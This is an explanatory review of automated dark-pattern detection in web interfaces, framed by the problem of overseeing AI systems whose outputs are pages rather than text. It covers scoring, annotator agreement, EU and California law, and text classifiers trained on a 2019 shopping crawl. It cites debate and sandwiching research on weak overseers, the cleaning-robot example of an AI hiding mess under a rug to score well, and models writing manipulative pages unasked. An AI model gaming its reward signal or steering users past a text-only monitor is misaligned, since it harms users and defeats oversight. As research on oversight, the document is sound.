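# Automated detection of dark patterns and what it shows about overseeing AI's visual outputs

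## Dark patterns and the oversight of outputs that are not text

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, deceives or obstructs users against their own interests. Dark patterns appear in websites, phone apps and pop-up boxes, and they usually benefit whoever runs the service. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes them as interfaces that lead people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Many contain no false statements and steer users through layout, colour, defaults or extra steps, so checking the words alone can miss them. Researchers have built software that looks for dark patterns automatically, and its record is relevant to the newer problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose outputs include web pages, charts and other things that a written transcript does not capture.

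Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the term in *Dark Patterns* (2010) while collecting material for a conference talk, and asked other designers for examples. He distinguished dark patterns from ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes, because they are crafted carefully and with a good grasp of psychology. He also excluded outright scams, since he wanted the tricks that legitimate companies use. The same year, he founded a website to document dark patterns. According to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, a profile on that site, lawmakers have since drawn on its concepts in the EU's Digital Services Act and California's privacy law, though people still disagree about what the term covers.

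One of Brignull's first examples was the preselected add-on: a budget airline put insurance in customers' baskets without asking, and they paid for it unless they noticed and removed it. A fake countdown puts customers under time pressure with a clock beside a product, but the offer doesn't change when the clock reaches zero. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and AI agents cope with dark patterns, cites an experiment in which countdown timers and low-stock messages raised purchases, especially among older consumers. A company can also put cancellation behind several pages of offers and reminders, so that leaving a subscription takes much longer than joining did.

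### Scalable oversight and its lean towards text

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI outputs that are too numerous or too difficult for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production. It compares two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on limited human attention, and on how to use it well while training a model. In the standard example, nobody can spend hours inspecting an office after each of a cleaning robot's practice runs, so the trainers rely on a signal that is easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then do well on that signal by pushing the mess under the rug. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused instead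 on skill, and on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of what a task requires.

For interfaces, attention is probably the scarcer of the two. Nobody can open every page a model writes, and Guo and colleagues observe that dark patterns are easy to miss in ordinary use, even though they can seem obvious once someone points them out.

Experiments on oversight need some way to tell whether the supervisor got the right answer, so researchers have tended to use text, code and puzzles. Bowman and colleagues based their work on "sandwiching", a design in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the results afterwards. To keep their first trial simple, they left out the experts and used multiple-choice questions that already had an answer key. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage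 points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, widened the range to nine tasks, each a question with two possible answers. They studied debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge was a model of equal or lesser ability than the debaters. Only one task involved images, and these were part of the question, so the judge still assessed a written answer.

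The first debate experiment used images. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had two agents compete to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the image was evidence for a question with a known answer, and the experiment did not test whether an image might mislead the person looking at it.

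More recent work has deliberately used tasks with checkable answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose programming problems and grid puzzles because correctness is easiest to measure there. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mostly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. The critic could give the judge concrete evidence, such as an input on which the program fails. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether this extends to domains where correctness is less clear-cut. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar focus in research on supervising a model's intermediate steps. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and code, and open-ended work often lacks the labels that the method needs.

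A critic reviewing a web page has no evidence as clear as an input that makes a program fail. It can report that one button is three times the size of another, but whether this misleads anyone depends on the viewers and can't be determined by a test suite.

### A cancellation page with accurate words

Suppose a model writes a cancellation page for a subscription service. The text at the top accurately states the renewal date, the price and the benefits that end with the plan. The "Keep my plan" button below it is large, blue and in the middle of the screen. The "Continue to cancel" button, also below the text, is small and grey, close in shade to the background.

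A transcript of the page's words would contain only a few true sentences and two clearly labelled options. A fair page with two equal buttons would produce an identical transcript. An overseer who reads only the text therefore cannot tell the two pages apart, however able or careful they are, because they would also need to know the colours and sizes.

The general term for this kind of steering by presentation is "interface interference". A narrower term is "false hierarchy", which *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) illustrates with nearly the same case, a blue button next to a plain grey one.

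The page is invented, but it closely resembles the Prime cancellation pages described in a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit against Amazon. The FTC (2023) alleged that those pages used animation, a contrasting blue and text to draw attention to "Remind me later" and "Keep my benefits" and away from "Continue to Cancel". It also alleged that Amazon put warning icons near the option to cancel, and that cancelling took at least six clicks. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

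Some of the clearest measurements of how much form matters compared with wording come from cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) reports an experiment in which removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although the change accounted for only 12 to 14% of the variation in people's answers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy regulation, gives a range of 20 to 30 points for the same change. It also reports that many variations in wording had no significant effect, though framing a button's label as a loss or a gain did. These results do not transfer directly to the cancellation page, because removing a button changes the first page's text as well as its look, and someone reading transcripts could at least notice that the button was missing.

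The evidence that a false hierarchy, such as a prominent button beside a faint one, harms users by itself is weaker than one might expect. Guo and colleagues planted dark patterns in 55 live consumer websites and had 29 people carry out shopping tasks on them. The participants avoided the false hierarchies every time, but avoided preselected options only 44% of the time and hidden information only 18%. All of them were fairly young and shopped online at least weekly. Guo and colleagues suspect that people have learned to resist such a common trick, so a less practised group might do worse. The cancellation page is therefore probably not among the more harmful dark patterns, but it is a useful example because it isolates what a transcript leaves out.

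### Why dark patterns make a good test case

Nonverbal output affects people partly through its appearance, structure or behaviour, not only through its words. Dark patterns are an unusually well-documented kind. Their harm lies in their effect on the viewer, and oversight of nonverbal output has to assess that effect.

The usual measures of commercial success do not reveal that harm, and may improve because of it. List Apart's *Dark Patterns*, an essay in a web-design magazine, points out that dark patterns tend to do very well in A/B tests, which compare how visitors respond to different versions of a page. A design that tricks people into signing up produces more sign-ups, so somebody has to assess the page itself to find the harm.

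One way to detect manipulative design is to measure its appearance directly. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) calculates and compares how strongly each button on a real banner attracts visual attention, instead of inferring manipulation from what people click. It does this partly because an experiment can test only a few of the many possible colours and button formats. The drawback is that the method uses a difference in prominence as a proxy for an effect on people that nobody has measured for that banner.

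Real examples of dark patterns are easy to find, but counts depend heavily on where and how researchers look. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 top German websites, in which 86% of the cookie banners with a "reject" option visually nudged users towards accepting. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, found only 25 instances of what it calls visual interference.

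People have also labelled many examples of dark patterns, and researchers use these labels as the ground truth for scoring detectors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, examined four datasets with a total of 5,561 labelled instances. These covered only 30 of the 68 types in their classification, so a score on these datasets doesn't measure how well a detector finds the other 38.

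AI models now write interfaces. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, showed that a model with suitable prompts and tools can produce a custom interface for virtually any request, and that people overwhelmingly preferred the results to ordinary formatted text, ignoring generation time. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) lists related commercial tools, including Vercel's v0, which turns a description into interface code, and Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's Canvas, which build documents, code and interfaces alongside a conversation. Some of the pages that models write contain dark patterns that nobody asked for. A log of the conversation contains the request and perhaps the code, but not the page as the user saw it.

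### What a detector receives, and how researchers score it

A detector is any automated system that decides whether an interface contains a dark pattern, and which one. What it can detect depends first on its input. When a browser loads a page, it turns the code into a tree of elements such as headings, forms and buttons, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Styling rules set each element's size and colour. Software that reads both the tree and the styles can in principle work out that "continue to cancel" is small and grey, but software that extracts only the text cannot.

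A screenshot shows the sizes, colours and positions that the user sees, but leaves out anything further down the page or behind a click. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a researcher can give it a screenshot and ask whether the page contains a dark pattern. Checking a cancellation process that spans several pages calls for an interaction trace, which is a record of the pages, actions and responses as someone moves through an interface.

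Guo and colleagues' tests of AI agents suggest what each kind of input leaves out. Agents that received page elements along with a screenshot avoided pop-up advertisements 93 to 100% of the time, compared with 66% for two agents that worked from screenshots alone. The close button was faint in the screenshot but present in the list of elements. But when advertisements were disguised as ordinary buttons, the screenshot-only agents avoided 84% of them, while the others avoided 45 to 69%. In some of these cases, the software had drawn a box around the button and left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. None of the differences between individual agents on a given type of dark pattern was statistically significant, so the difference in inputs is a plausible explanation more than a measured effect.

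A detector is scored on precision, the share of its alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. Suppose 20 of 100 pages contain a dark pattern according to the human labels, and a detector raises 20 alarms, of which 15 are right and five are false. It misses five real cases, so its precision and recall are both 15 of 20, or 75%. With 15 false alarms instead of five, recall would stay at 75% but precision would fall to 50%.

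F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.75 for the original detector and 0.60 for the noisier one. A detector that flagged all 100 pages would have perfect recall, 20% precision and an F1 of 0.33. Accuracy is a poor guide when most pages are clean, since a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 pages. Elasky and colleagues similarly avoid accuracy because it would reward a judge that always gave the same verdict.

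Another choice matters when there are several categories. Suppose 16 of the 20 real cases are fake countdowns and the other four are pages like the cancellation example. Suppose also that the detector's 15 correct detections and five false alarms all involve countdowns.

| | Real cases | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake countdown | 16 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 94% | 0.83 |
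| Interface interference | 4 | 0 | 0 | no alarms | 0% | 0 |

A micro average pools all the cases before computing the score, which gives the same F1 as before, 0.75. A macro average computes a score for each category and takes the mean, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Here it gives 0.42. Someone who saw only the 0.75 could not tell that the detector missed all four cancellation pages.

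## What counts as a dark pattern and how far people agree

A detector's score depends on what the human labellers counted as a dark pattern. Most definitions combine three criteria: what the designer intended, whether the interface's form matches a listed pattern, and how it affects users' choices. Clear cases meet all three. For example, an airline that adds insurance to customers' baskets without asking does so on purpose, uses a trick from the standard lists, and sells insurance to people who didn't want it.

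The criteria can lead to different classifications in harder cases, three of which have come up in recent labelling work. In one, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal information) demands a government-issued ID before telling someone what it holds about them. In another, a shop has a bright red "buy" button. In the third, a different shop shows a sign-in box that covers the page and has no close button.

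### Intent

Brignull originally distinguished dark patterns from ordinary bad design by the designer's intent. This matches how people usually assign blame, but intent is rarely visible on the page. A red "buy" button looks the same whether the designer hoped to rush customers or only wanted them to find it.

Chen, Shen and colleagues ran into this problem in *Deception at Scale* (2026) when they labelled shopping-page components written by AI models. After a trial on 30 components, they decided that they could not label designs by appearance alone, so they had the models answer three questions about each design: how it looked and why, what made it appear, and what users could do with it. Some answers described red buttons as a way to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". Such an answer gives an annotator a reason to label the button a dark pattern, but it doesn't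 change what the shopper sees. It is also fairly weak evidence of intent, because a model wrote it on request and it may not describe what shaped the code.

The answers were more useful for sign-in boxes. Chen and colleagues point out that a membership form is a problem only if the user did not want to join, and a picture of the form does not show how the user got there. Some models wrote that the box would appear after a visitor had browsed for a set time. On a working site, someone could check this claim about how the page behaves.

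Intent is also hard to assign to a business. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, an interview study of people who work in or with regulators, Rossi and Parkin (2026) note that small businesses may unknowingly adopt dark patterns from outside suppliers. A company that always keeps the best-selling version of a page could also end up with a misleading one that nobody planned. The data broker may have mixed motives, since it needs to keep impostors out but may also be glad that few people complete a request.

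### Form

Checking a page against a list of dark patterns avoids guesses about motive, but people have to agree on the list. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counted 69 types of dark pattern across eight academic works. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray and colleagues, 2024) merged 11 academic and regulatory sources into an ontology, or organised vocabulary, that has three levels, with five broad strategies at the top.

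| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Presentation pushes users towards certain choices | A large "keep my plan" button beside a faint one for cancelling |
| Forced action | Users must complete extra steps to use a feature | A sign-in box that nobody can dismiss |
| Social engineering | Social pressure or common biases make users comply | A countdown clock beside a product |
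| Sneaking | The interface hides or delays important information | A fee that appears only at the end of checkout |
| Obstruction | Needless difficulty discourages an action | Several pages of offers before a member can cancel |

The 25 middle-level patterns below these describe a more concrete approach without tying it to particular content, and the 35 low-level patterns describe specific ways of carrying it out. For instance, the faint "cancel" button is interface interference at the top level, manipulation of the choice architecture at the middle level, and a false hierarchy at the low level. Two annotators can therefore agree that a page's presentation steers people and still disagree about the low-level label.

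Annotators still need judgement to apply the definitions. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, used the ontology to label how data brokers handle people's requests for their own data. One of its patterns, "creating barriers", covers interfaces that prevent a task, or complicate it unnecessarily, to discourage the user. To apply this to an identity check, an annotator has to decide how much checking is necessary, and arguably also why the broker asks for it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a broker that demands a government ID, a social security number or a biometric check beyond what is reasonably necessary. A confirmation email would presumably be acceptable, but the ontology doesn't specify how to label checks between these two extremes.

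A red "buy" button can count as a dark pattern because the definition is very broad. The low-level pattern "positive or negative framing" includes any use of language, style or colour to evoke emotion and steer the user, which covers much ordinary advertising. Chen and colleagues counted 226 uses of colour to encourage action, about a fifth of all the dark-pattern instances in their data. Someone who considers a red "buy" button normal shop design would count considerably fewer dark patterns in the same components.

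*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a different test of form, comparing an interface with the standard version of the same function. A design is dark if it lacks something the standard version includes and the difference benefits the owner to the user's detriment. This test gives a sensible result for the red button, since bright "buy" buttons are standard. Whether the sign-in box counts as dark depends on the chosen standard. If shops normally let people buy as guests, a compulsory account is a departure, but if enough shops drop guest checkout, it stops being one even though customers are no better off. *Beyond Dark Patterns* suggests that regulators and organisations could compare and debate standards, which would make the choice explicit, though they would still have to choose one.

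### Effect

Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, examined why people object to dark patterns and described six attributes of these designs. Four change the available choices, by making options unequal, restricting them, treating groups of users differently, or steering people covertly. The other two distort information, by deceiving users or hiding things from them. But having one of these attributes does not show that a design is wrong. For example, most bank customers would probably want to be made to confirm a large payment, even though this restricts what they can do.

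They therefore set out four grounds for objecting to a design. It may harm the individual user, through loss of money or privacy, or wasted time and attention. It may harm people collectively, for instance by weakening competition or trust in a market. It may defeat the purpose of a regulation, or it may undermine the user's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. Each ground calls for different evidence. Purchase records may show a financial loss, but a loss of autonomy depends on whether people understood the choice and would stand by it.

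For the identity check, these grounds conflict. The person making the request loses some time and privacy, but without any check an impostor could obtain someone else's data. The check also reduces the number of completed requests whether or not it is justified, so a fall in that number doesn't show whether the check is justified. It is more useful to compare the check with a lighter one that would stop impostors equally well.

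Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, directly measured how dark patterns affect people's choices. They offered a sample of US adults a data-protection service of doubtful value, and randomly assigned them to a version of the offer with no dark patterns, mild ones or aggressive ones. The plain version let people accept or decline. The mild version marked acceptance as recommended and required further steps to decline. The aggressive version added more screens, with a wait before people could move on. About 11% of people signed up in the plain version, 26% in the mild version and 42% in the aggressive version.

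Because people were assigned at random, the increases of about 15 and 31 percentage points are good evidence that the designs changed people's decisions. We can't tell from them whose decisions changed, since about 11 of every 26 people who signed up under the mild version would presumably have done so anyway. Each version also combined several tricks, but Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tricks separately in a second experiment and found hidden information, trick questions and obstruction particularly effective. This fits fairly well with Guo and colleagues' shopping study, in which people resisted false hierarchies much better than hidden information.

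A design has an effect only relative to some baseline, and for many designs the right baseline is unclear. A grey "buy" button that customers overlook also changes what they do, so it isn't obviously a neutral baseline for judging a red one. Nobody will run a randomised experiment for every page a detector examines, so in practice annotators look at a page and predict its effect. The detector's score then depends on whether their predictions agree.

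### How far annotators agree

Sun and colleagues gave their annotators a two-step test, under which friction alone was not enough to make an interface a dark pattern. Annotators first decided whether the interface violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity, including whether each required step seemed necessary. If it did, they categorized it by the main way it hindered the request.

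Two annotators read the research literature and regulators' guidance, then independently labelled 20 data brokers. Their agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.52. After discussing their disagreements and clarifying the boundary cases, they labelled another 20 brokers, and kappa rose to 0.74.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

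Suppose two annotators each flag 20 of 100 pages. If they flagged pages at random, both would flag a given page 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 68%. If 12 of their flags fall on the same pages, they agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither flagged. Observed agreement is then 84%, but kappa is only (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50. With 16 shared flags, observed agreement is 92% and kappa is 0.75. In this example, the rise in kappa from 0.52 to 0.74 is roughly equivalent to going from 12 shared flags out of 20 to 16.

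The improvement calls for some caution. The two figures come from different sets of 20 brokers, and the later set may simply have been easier. One annotator had carried out all the requests, and the labelling relied on that person's recordings, notes and spoken commentary, which could have swayed the other annotator. After the 40 shared cases, a single annotator labelled the remaining 60, so there is no measure of agreement on those.

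Chen and colleagues used a larger team and also had trouble reaching agreement. Four annotators with backgrounds in interaction design labelled components independently, and their disagreement was still high after two rounds. Some patterns were easy to agree on, while others depended on details such as a component's size or how a user might interact with it. The team reviewed the definitions and added rules for particular contexts. Agreement across all six rounds averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the analysis kept only patterns that at least two annotators had marked on the same component.

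Krippendorff's alpha works with more than two annotators, and compares the disagreement between them with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

A component can contain several dark patterns, so Chen and colleagues used a measure that counts partial agreement, the Jaccard distance. It is one minus the share of labels that two annotators have in common. If one person marks a false hierarchy and a forced sign-in and another marks only the false hierarchy, they share one label out of two, and the distance is 0.5. An alpha of 0.82 means the average distance was 18% of what chance would produce. The broker audit's kappa of 0.74 didn't count partial agreement, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

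High agreement shows that annotators applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be wrong. If annotators follow a handbook that counts urgent colours as dark patterns, they will agree about red buttons, but a team with a different handbook could agree just as well that red buttons are not dark patterns. Discussion can therefore raise alpha without bringing the labels closer to the effect on users.

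### How label errors limit a detector's score

Errors in the labels lower the measured score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 20 of 100 pages contain a dark pattern, and an annotator finds 16 of them but also flags four clean pages. A perfect detector flags all 20. Scored against the annotator's labels, it has 16 correct detections, four apparent false alarms and four apparent misses. Its precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 80%, while a detector that copied all of the annotator's mistakes would score 100%.

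Kappa gives a rough idea of the annotator's true error rate, which nobody can observe. The table is for two hypothetical annotators who are equally good and make their mistakes independently, again with 20 real cases among 100 pages.

| Real cases each annotator finds | Clean pages each one flags | Expected kappa between them | F1 of a perfect detector scored against one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
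| 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 19 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

On the same assumptions, the kappas of 0.52 and 0.74 from the broker audit correspond to ceilings of about 0.78 and 0.89. These figures are illustrative. Annotators who settle their disagreements by discussion probably produce better labels than either would alone, which raises the ceiling. But annotators who learned from the same handbook may share mistakes that kappa can't detect, so the real ceiling could be lower than the table shows. A gap of two or three points between detectors means little if the labels are no more accurate than this.

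The calculation also assumes that every page has a right answer, but there may not be one for an identity check that is only slightly more burdensome than necessary. Sun and colleagues decline to treat such cases as simple annotation errors, which seems right. A detector that reported them as uncertain would be more useful than one that guessed the annotator's label, although reporting uncertainty earns no credit under the usual scoring.

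### Legal definitions

Laws mostly identify dark patterns by their effect on users, and sometimes also list prohibited forms. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish what their users post. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The prohibition has two large gaps. It does not cover a shop that only sells its own goods, and it excludes practices already covered by the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or its data-protection law, the GDPR.

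California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making or choice. Agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent. Under the state's regulations, intent is a factor but not a decisive one. A business that knows about a harmful interface and leaves it in place may be liable even if it never meant to mislead anyone. The law also gives Californians the right to see their data, and businesses are expected to verify who is asking, so an identity check can't be unlawful merely because it adds a step.

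The broadest of these definitions is in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the Commission says predates subscription-based digital services and in-app purchases. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would cover every trader with an online interface and close the gap that the Digital Services Act left. Because the interface need only be "likely" to have these effects, it seems a regulator would not have to prove that a design had already misled anyone.

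An annex to the proposed Digital Fairness Act lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend it without new legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in the news report *Digital Fairness Act*, gives Euronews's count of ten such designs, based on the text before publication. They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that another article of the proposal would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules on digital fairness. The proposal is not yet law, as the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force.

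A list of banned designs would make some labels much easier to assign. Software can often find a pre-ticked add-on in a page's code, and if the list banned it, nobody would need to argue about whether it harmed the customer. False low-stock claims would still be hard to label, because "only 2 left" looks the same whether it is true or false. To check them, Rossi and Parkin report, regulators have to get the actual stock levels from the business, sometimes by formal request or inspection.

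### What regulators need from a detector

Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine practitioners in the EU between January and April 2025. Most worked for consumer-protection or data-protection agencies, and the others came from a policy body, a campaigning organisation and a business. Rossi and Parkin recruited them through personal contacts and recommendations. The group is small, but few people do this work.

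Most of the interviewees cared about legal violations and had little use for the term "dark pattern". One, at a consumer-protection agency, said that the mere mention of a dark pattern meant nothing to them. A regulator has to show that a particular screen breaches a particular provision, and for many dark patterns no provision or past judgment clearly applies. Preselected consent boxes are an exception, because the GDPR requires consent to be an unambiguous indication of agreement and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a preselected box does not meet this standard. No comparably clear rule limits how much brighter one button may be than another. One interviewee at a data-protection agency said that assessments of interfaces are quite subjective and that the agency does not take the risk without strong evidence.

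Practitioners also disagreed about the criteria. Another interviewee at a data-protection agency thought the intention to mislead had to be "striking". One at a consumer-protection agency described evidence of how dark patterns affect people, including consumer surveys and measurements of bodily signs of stress. These two interviewees could reasonably judge the same page differently.

Detectors seem most useful to regulators at the start of an investigation, when an agency scans many sites and decides which deserve attention. Accuracy matters less at this stage, because a person will examine anything the agency pursues. One interviewee said an AI tool being tested had found more possible dark patterns than the staff had. The staff rejected some of its findings but thought many were useful leads. Another tool had wrongly reported that information was missing. All the practitioners expected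 people to make the legal decisions.

Later in a case, the evidence has to survive a challenge in court. Practitioners wanted timestamps, a record of how the tool reached its result, and a process that others could inspect and repeat. Several considered open-source code essential. They also needed to keep investigations confidential, which makes it awkward to send material to a company's proprietary model. Rossi and Parkin compared these needs with existing academic tools and found that most did not timestamp what they collected. Only the tools for cookie banners were clearly built to identify legal violations.

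The practitioners' needs also affect which scores are relevant. Academic detectors usually aim to cover many types of dark pattern, but an agency tends to run a campaign against one practice in one sector, so it needs the precision and recall for that practice rather than an average over 30 categories. More alarms aren't necessarily welcome, since staff must check each one, and one interviewee remarked that regulators could not fine 30,000 businesses in 100 years. The same person worried that agencies might pursue certain practices simply because tools for finding them are easier to build, which would be hard to reconcile with a regulator's duty to be impartial.

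## Detectors that read a page's text and code

Most early work on finding dark patterns used the text and code of web pages, which a program can easily extract from thousands of pages. In 2019, *Dark Patterns at Scale* used software to browse shopping websites and sort the text it collected, but people judged which text showed dark patterns. Other researchers later trained automatic detectors on that text or wrote rules for detecting dark patterns in cookie banners.

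### The 2019 crawl of shopping websites

The team started with a list of 361,102 popular websites. They used a commercial classification service to pick out the shops and kept the 19,455 that were in English. To find product pages, they built a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. It ranked each shop's links by how much they resembled the addresses of product pages, and confirmed a product page by looking for an "add to cart" button. It found 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.

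A second crawler simulated a purchase. It chose options such as size and colour, added the product to the cart, opened the cart and went to the checkout, but didn't pay. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on 66. On another 14 it filled the cart but couldn't go further, usually because the product needed complicated choices, such as the dimensions of a rug. The crawler saved each page's source code, a screenshot at every change, and a record of the network traffic.

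It also divided every page into segments, small blocks of visible text such as a price, a button label or a stock message, and captured text that appeared later, such as a ticking countdown. This gave about 13 million segments, too many to read. The team replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" counted as the same text, and then deleted duplicates. This left about 1.3 million texts.

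The team then clustered the texts, grouping similar ones without predefined categories. They represented each text by the words it contained, ignoring word order, and an algorithm sorted the texts into 10,277 clusters. One researcher scanned all the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then examined 200 of these, using screenshots and visits to the websites for context. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74. They settled their disagreements, and one researcher went through the rest. The team found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shops, about 11% of the shops studied.

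The software did not determine whether anything was a dark pattern, so it was not strictly a detector, and nobody can calculate its recall. *Dark Patterns at Scale* treats the count as a lower bound. The crawler stored each segment's colour and size, but the clustering used only the wording, which helps explain why the crawl found so few cases of visual interference. Researchers came across those cases while looking at pages they had selected for their text.

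### Fake timers and invented customers

The crawler returned to the shops every four hours for five days, because a single screenshot could not show whether a countdown was false. The team joined the screenshots of each timer into a video and counted the timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer was still available after the time ran out.

Activity messages, such as a note that someone in another city has just bought the product, required the team to read each page's source code. Some pages used a random number generator to state how many people were "currently viewing" an item, and others repeated a fixed set of old notifications. One shop combined made-up names and locations with a fixed list of products. Repeated visits alone might not have exposed the random numbers, because real visitor counts also go up and down.

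For low-stock messages, the team combined the two methods. They looked for shops whose stock figures changed between visits, then worked out how each page produced them. At 16 shops the figure fell on a fixed schedule, and at one the page generated it at random.

| Message | Instances | Found to be deceptive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | 157 | Screenshots from repeated visits |
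| Activity message | 313 | 29 | Source code |
| Low-stock message | 632 | 17 | Repeated visits and source code |

The last two counts of deceptive messages are probably too low, because reading the code works only if the page generates the message in the user's browser. If the company's server invents a number and sends the finished sentence, the page's code contains nothing suspicious. The team could not tell whether activity messages of this kind were true, so it left them out.

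The team used the recorded network traffic to identify who supplied the messages. If a page announced that Jane from Washington had bought something, they searched the traffic for that name and place to find the server that had sent them. They identified 22 outside suppliers, whose software was on 1,066 of the shops. The makers of one plugin advertised that it would "create fake orders". A detector could look for these suppliers' scripts, much as ad blockers look for known advertisers, although a shop might use the same plugin to report real sales.

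### Classifiers trained on the crawl's text

In *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, Yada, Feng and colleagues (2022) used the collection to train automatic detectors. Removing blank and duplicate entries left 1,178 dark-pattern texts. They also extracted 14,208 ordinary texts from the same shops and randomly selected 1,178 of them to match. The dark-pattern texts include "In Stock only 3 left" and "No thanks. I don't like free things", while the ordinary ones include "International Shipping Policy" and "Clothes, Shoes & Accessories".

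The best results came from RoBERTa, a language model that is pretrained on a large body of general text and can be trained further for a particular task. Its base version reached an F1 of 0.966 and a larger version reached 0.975. Yada and colleagues got these figures by dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn, after training on the other four.

Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did nearly as well, reaching 0.960. Here it adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, so the task seems to depend mostly on vocabulary.

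In a follow-up paper, *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?*, Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024) examined which words most influenced the predictions of a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. They used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by varying the input and recording how the output changes. "Selling" had the highest average score, at 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Few", "expire", "last", "limited" and "only" were also influential. They grouped such words by whether they suggest scarcity, popularity, urgency or a special offer.

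Some of the other words are harder to explain. "Yes", "would" and "no" were all in the top five, perhaps because of buttons that shame people for declining an offer. "Port" came fourth, and is presumably a fragment of a longer word.

The F1 of 0.966 measures how well a model distinguishes the wording of common sales tactics from unrelated shop text. About 90% of the original 1,818 instances belong to six types of message that are recognisable from their words: low stock, countdowns, other customers' activity, shaming, limited-time offers and high demand. The score doesn't measure whether a message is false, because the crawl counted low-stock messages as dark patterns whether or not they were true.

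The ordinary texts also make the test fairly easy, since a shipping policy has little in common with a stock warning. A harmless sentence that uses the same words as a warning, such as "This lamp is sold only in blue", would be harder to classify. Shops that use the same plugin may also display almost identical messages. If one copy is in the training data and another in the test data, the model can score well by memorising it.

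On real pages, ordinary text greatly outnumbers dark patterns. The base model's precision of 97.9% and recall of 95.4% imply that it flagged about 2% of the ordinary texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 290 of all 14,208 ordinary texts and correctly flag about 1,120 dark patterns, so its precision would fall to roughly 79%.

In *Unmasking Dark Patterns*, Ramteke, Tembhurne and colleagues (2024) tested a similar model that had labelled short texts with 96% accuracy. When they ran it line by line on two well-known live shopping websites, it labelled between a quarter and a third of the lines as dark patterns. They report no human labels for those pages, but such a high share suggests many false alarms.

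### Rules for cookie banners

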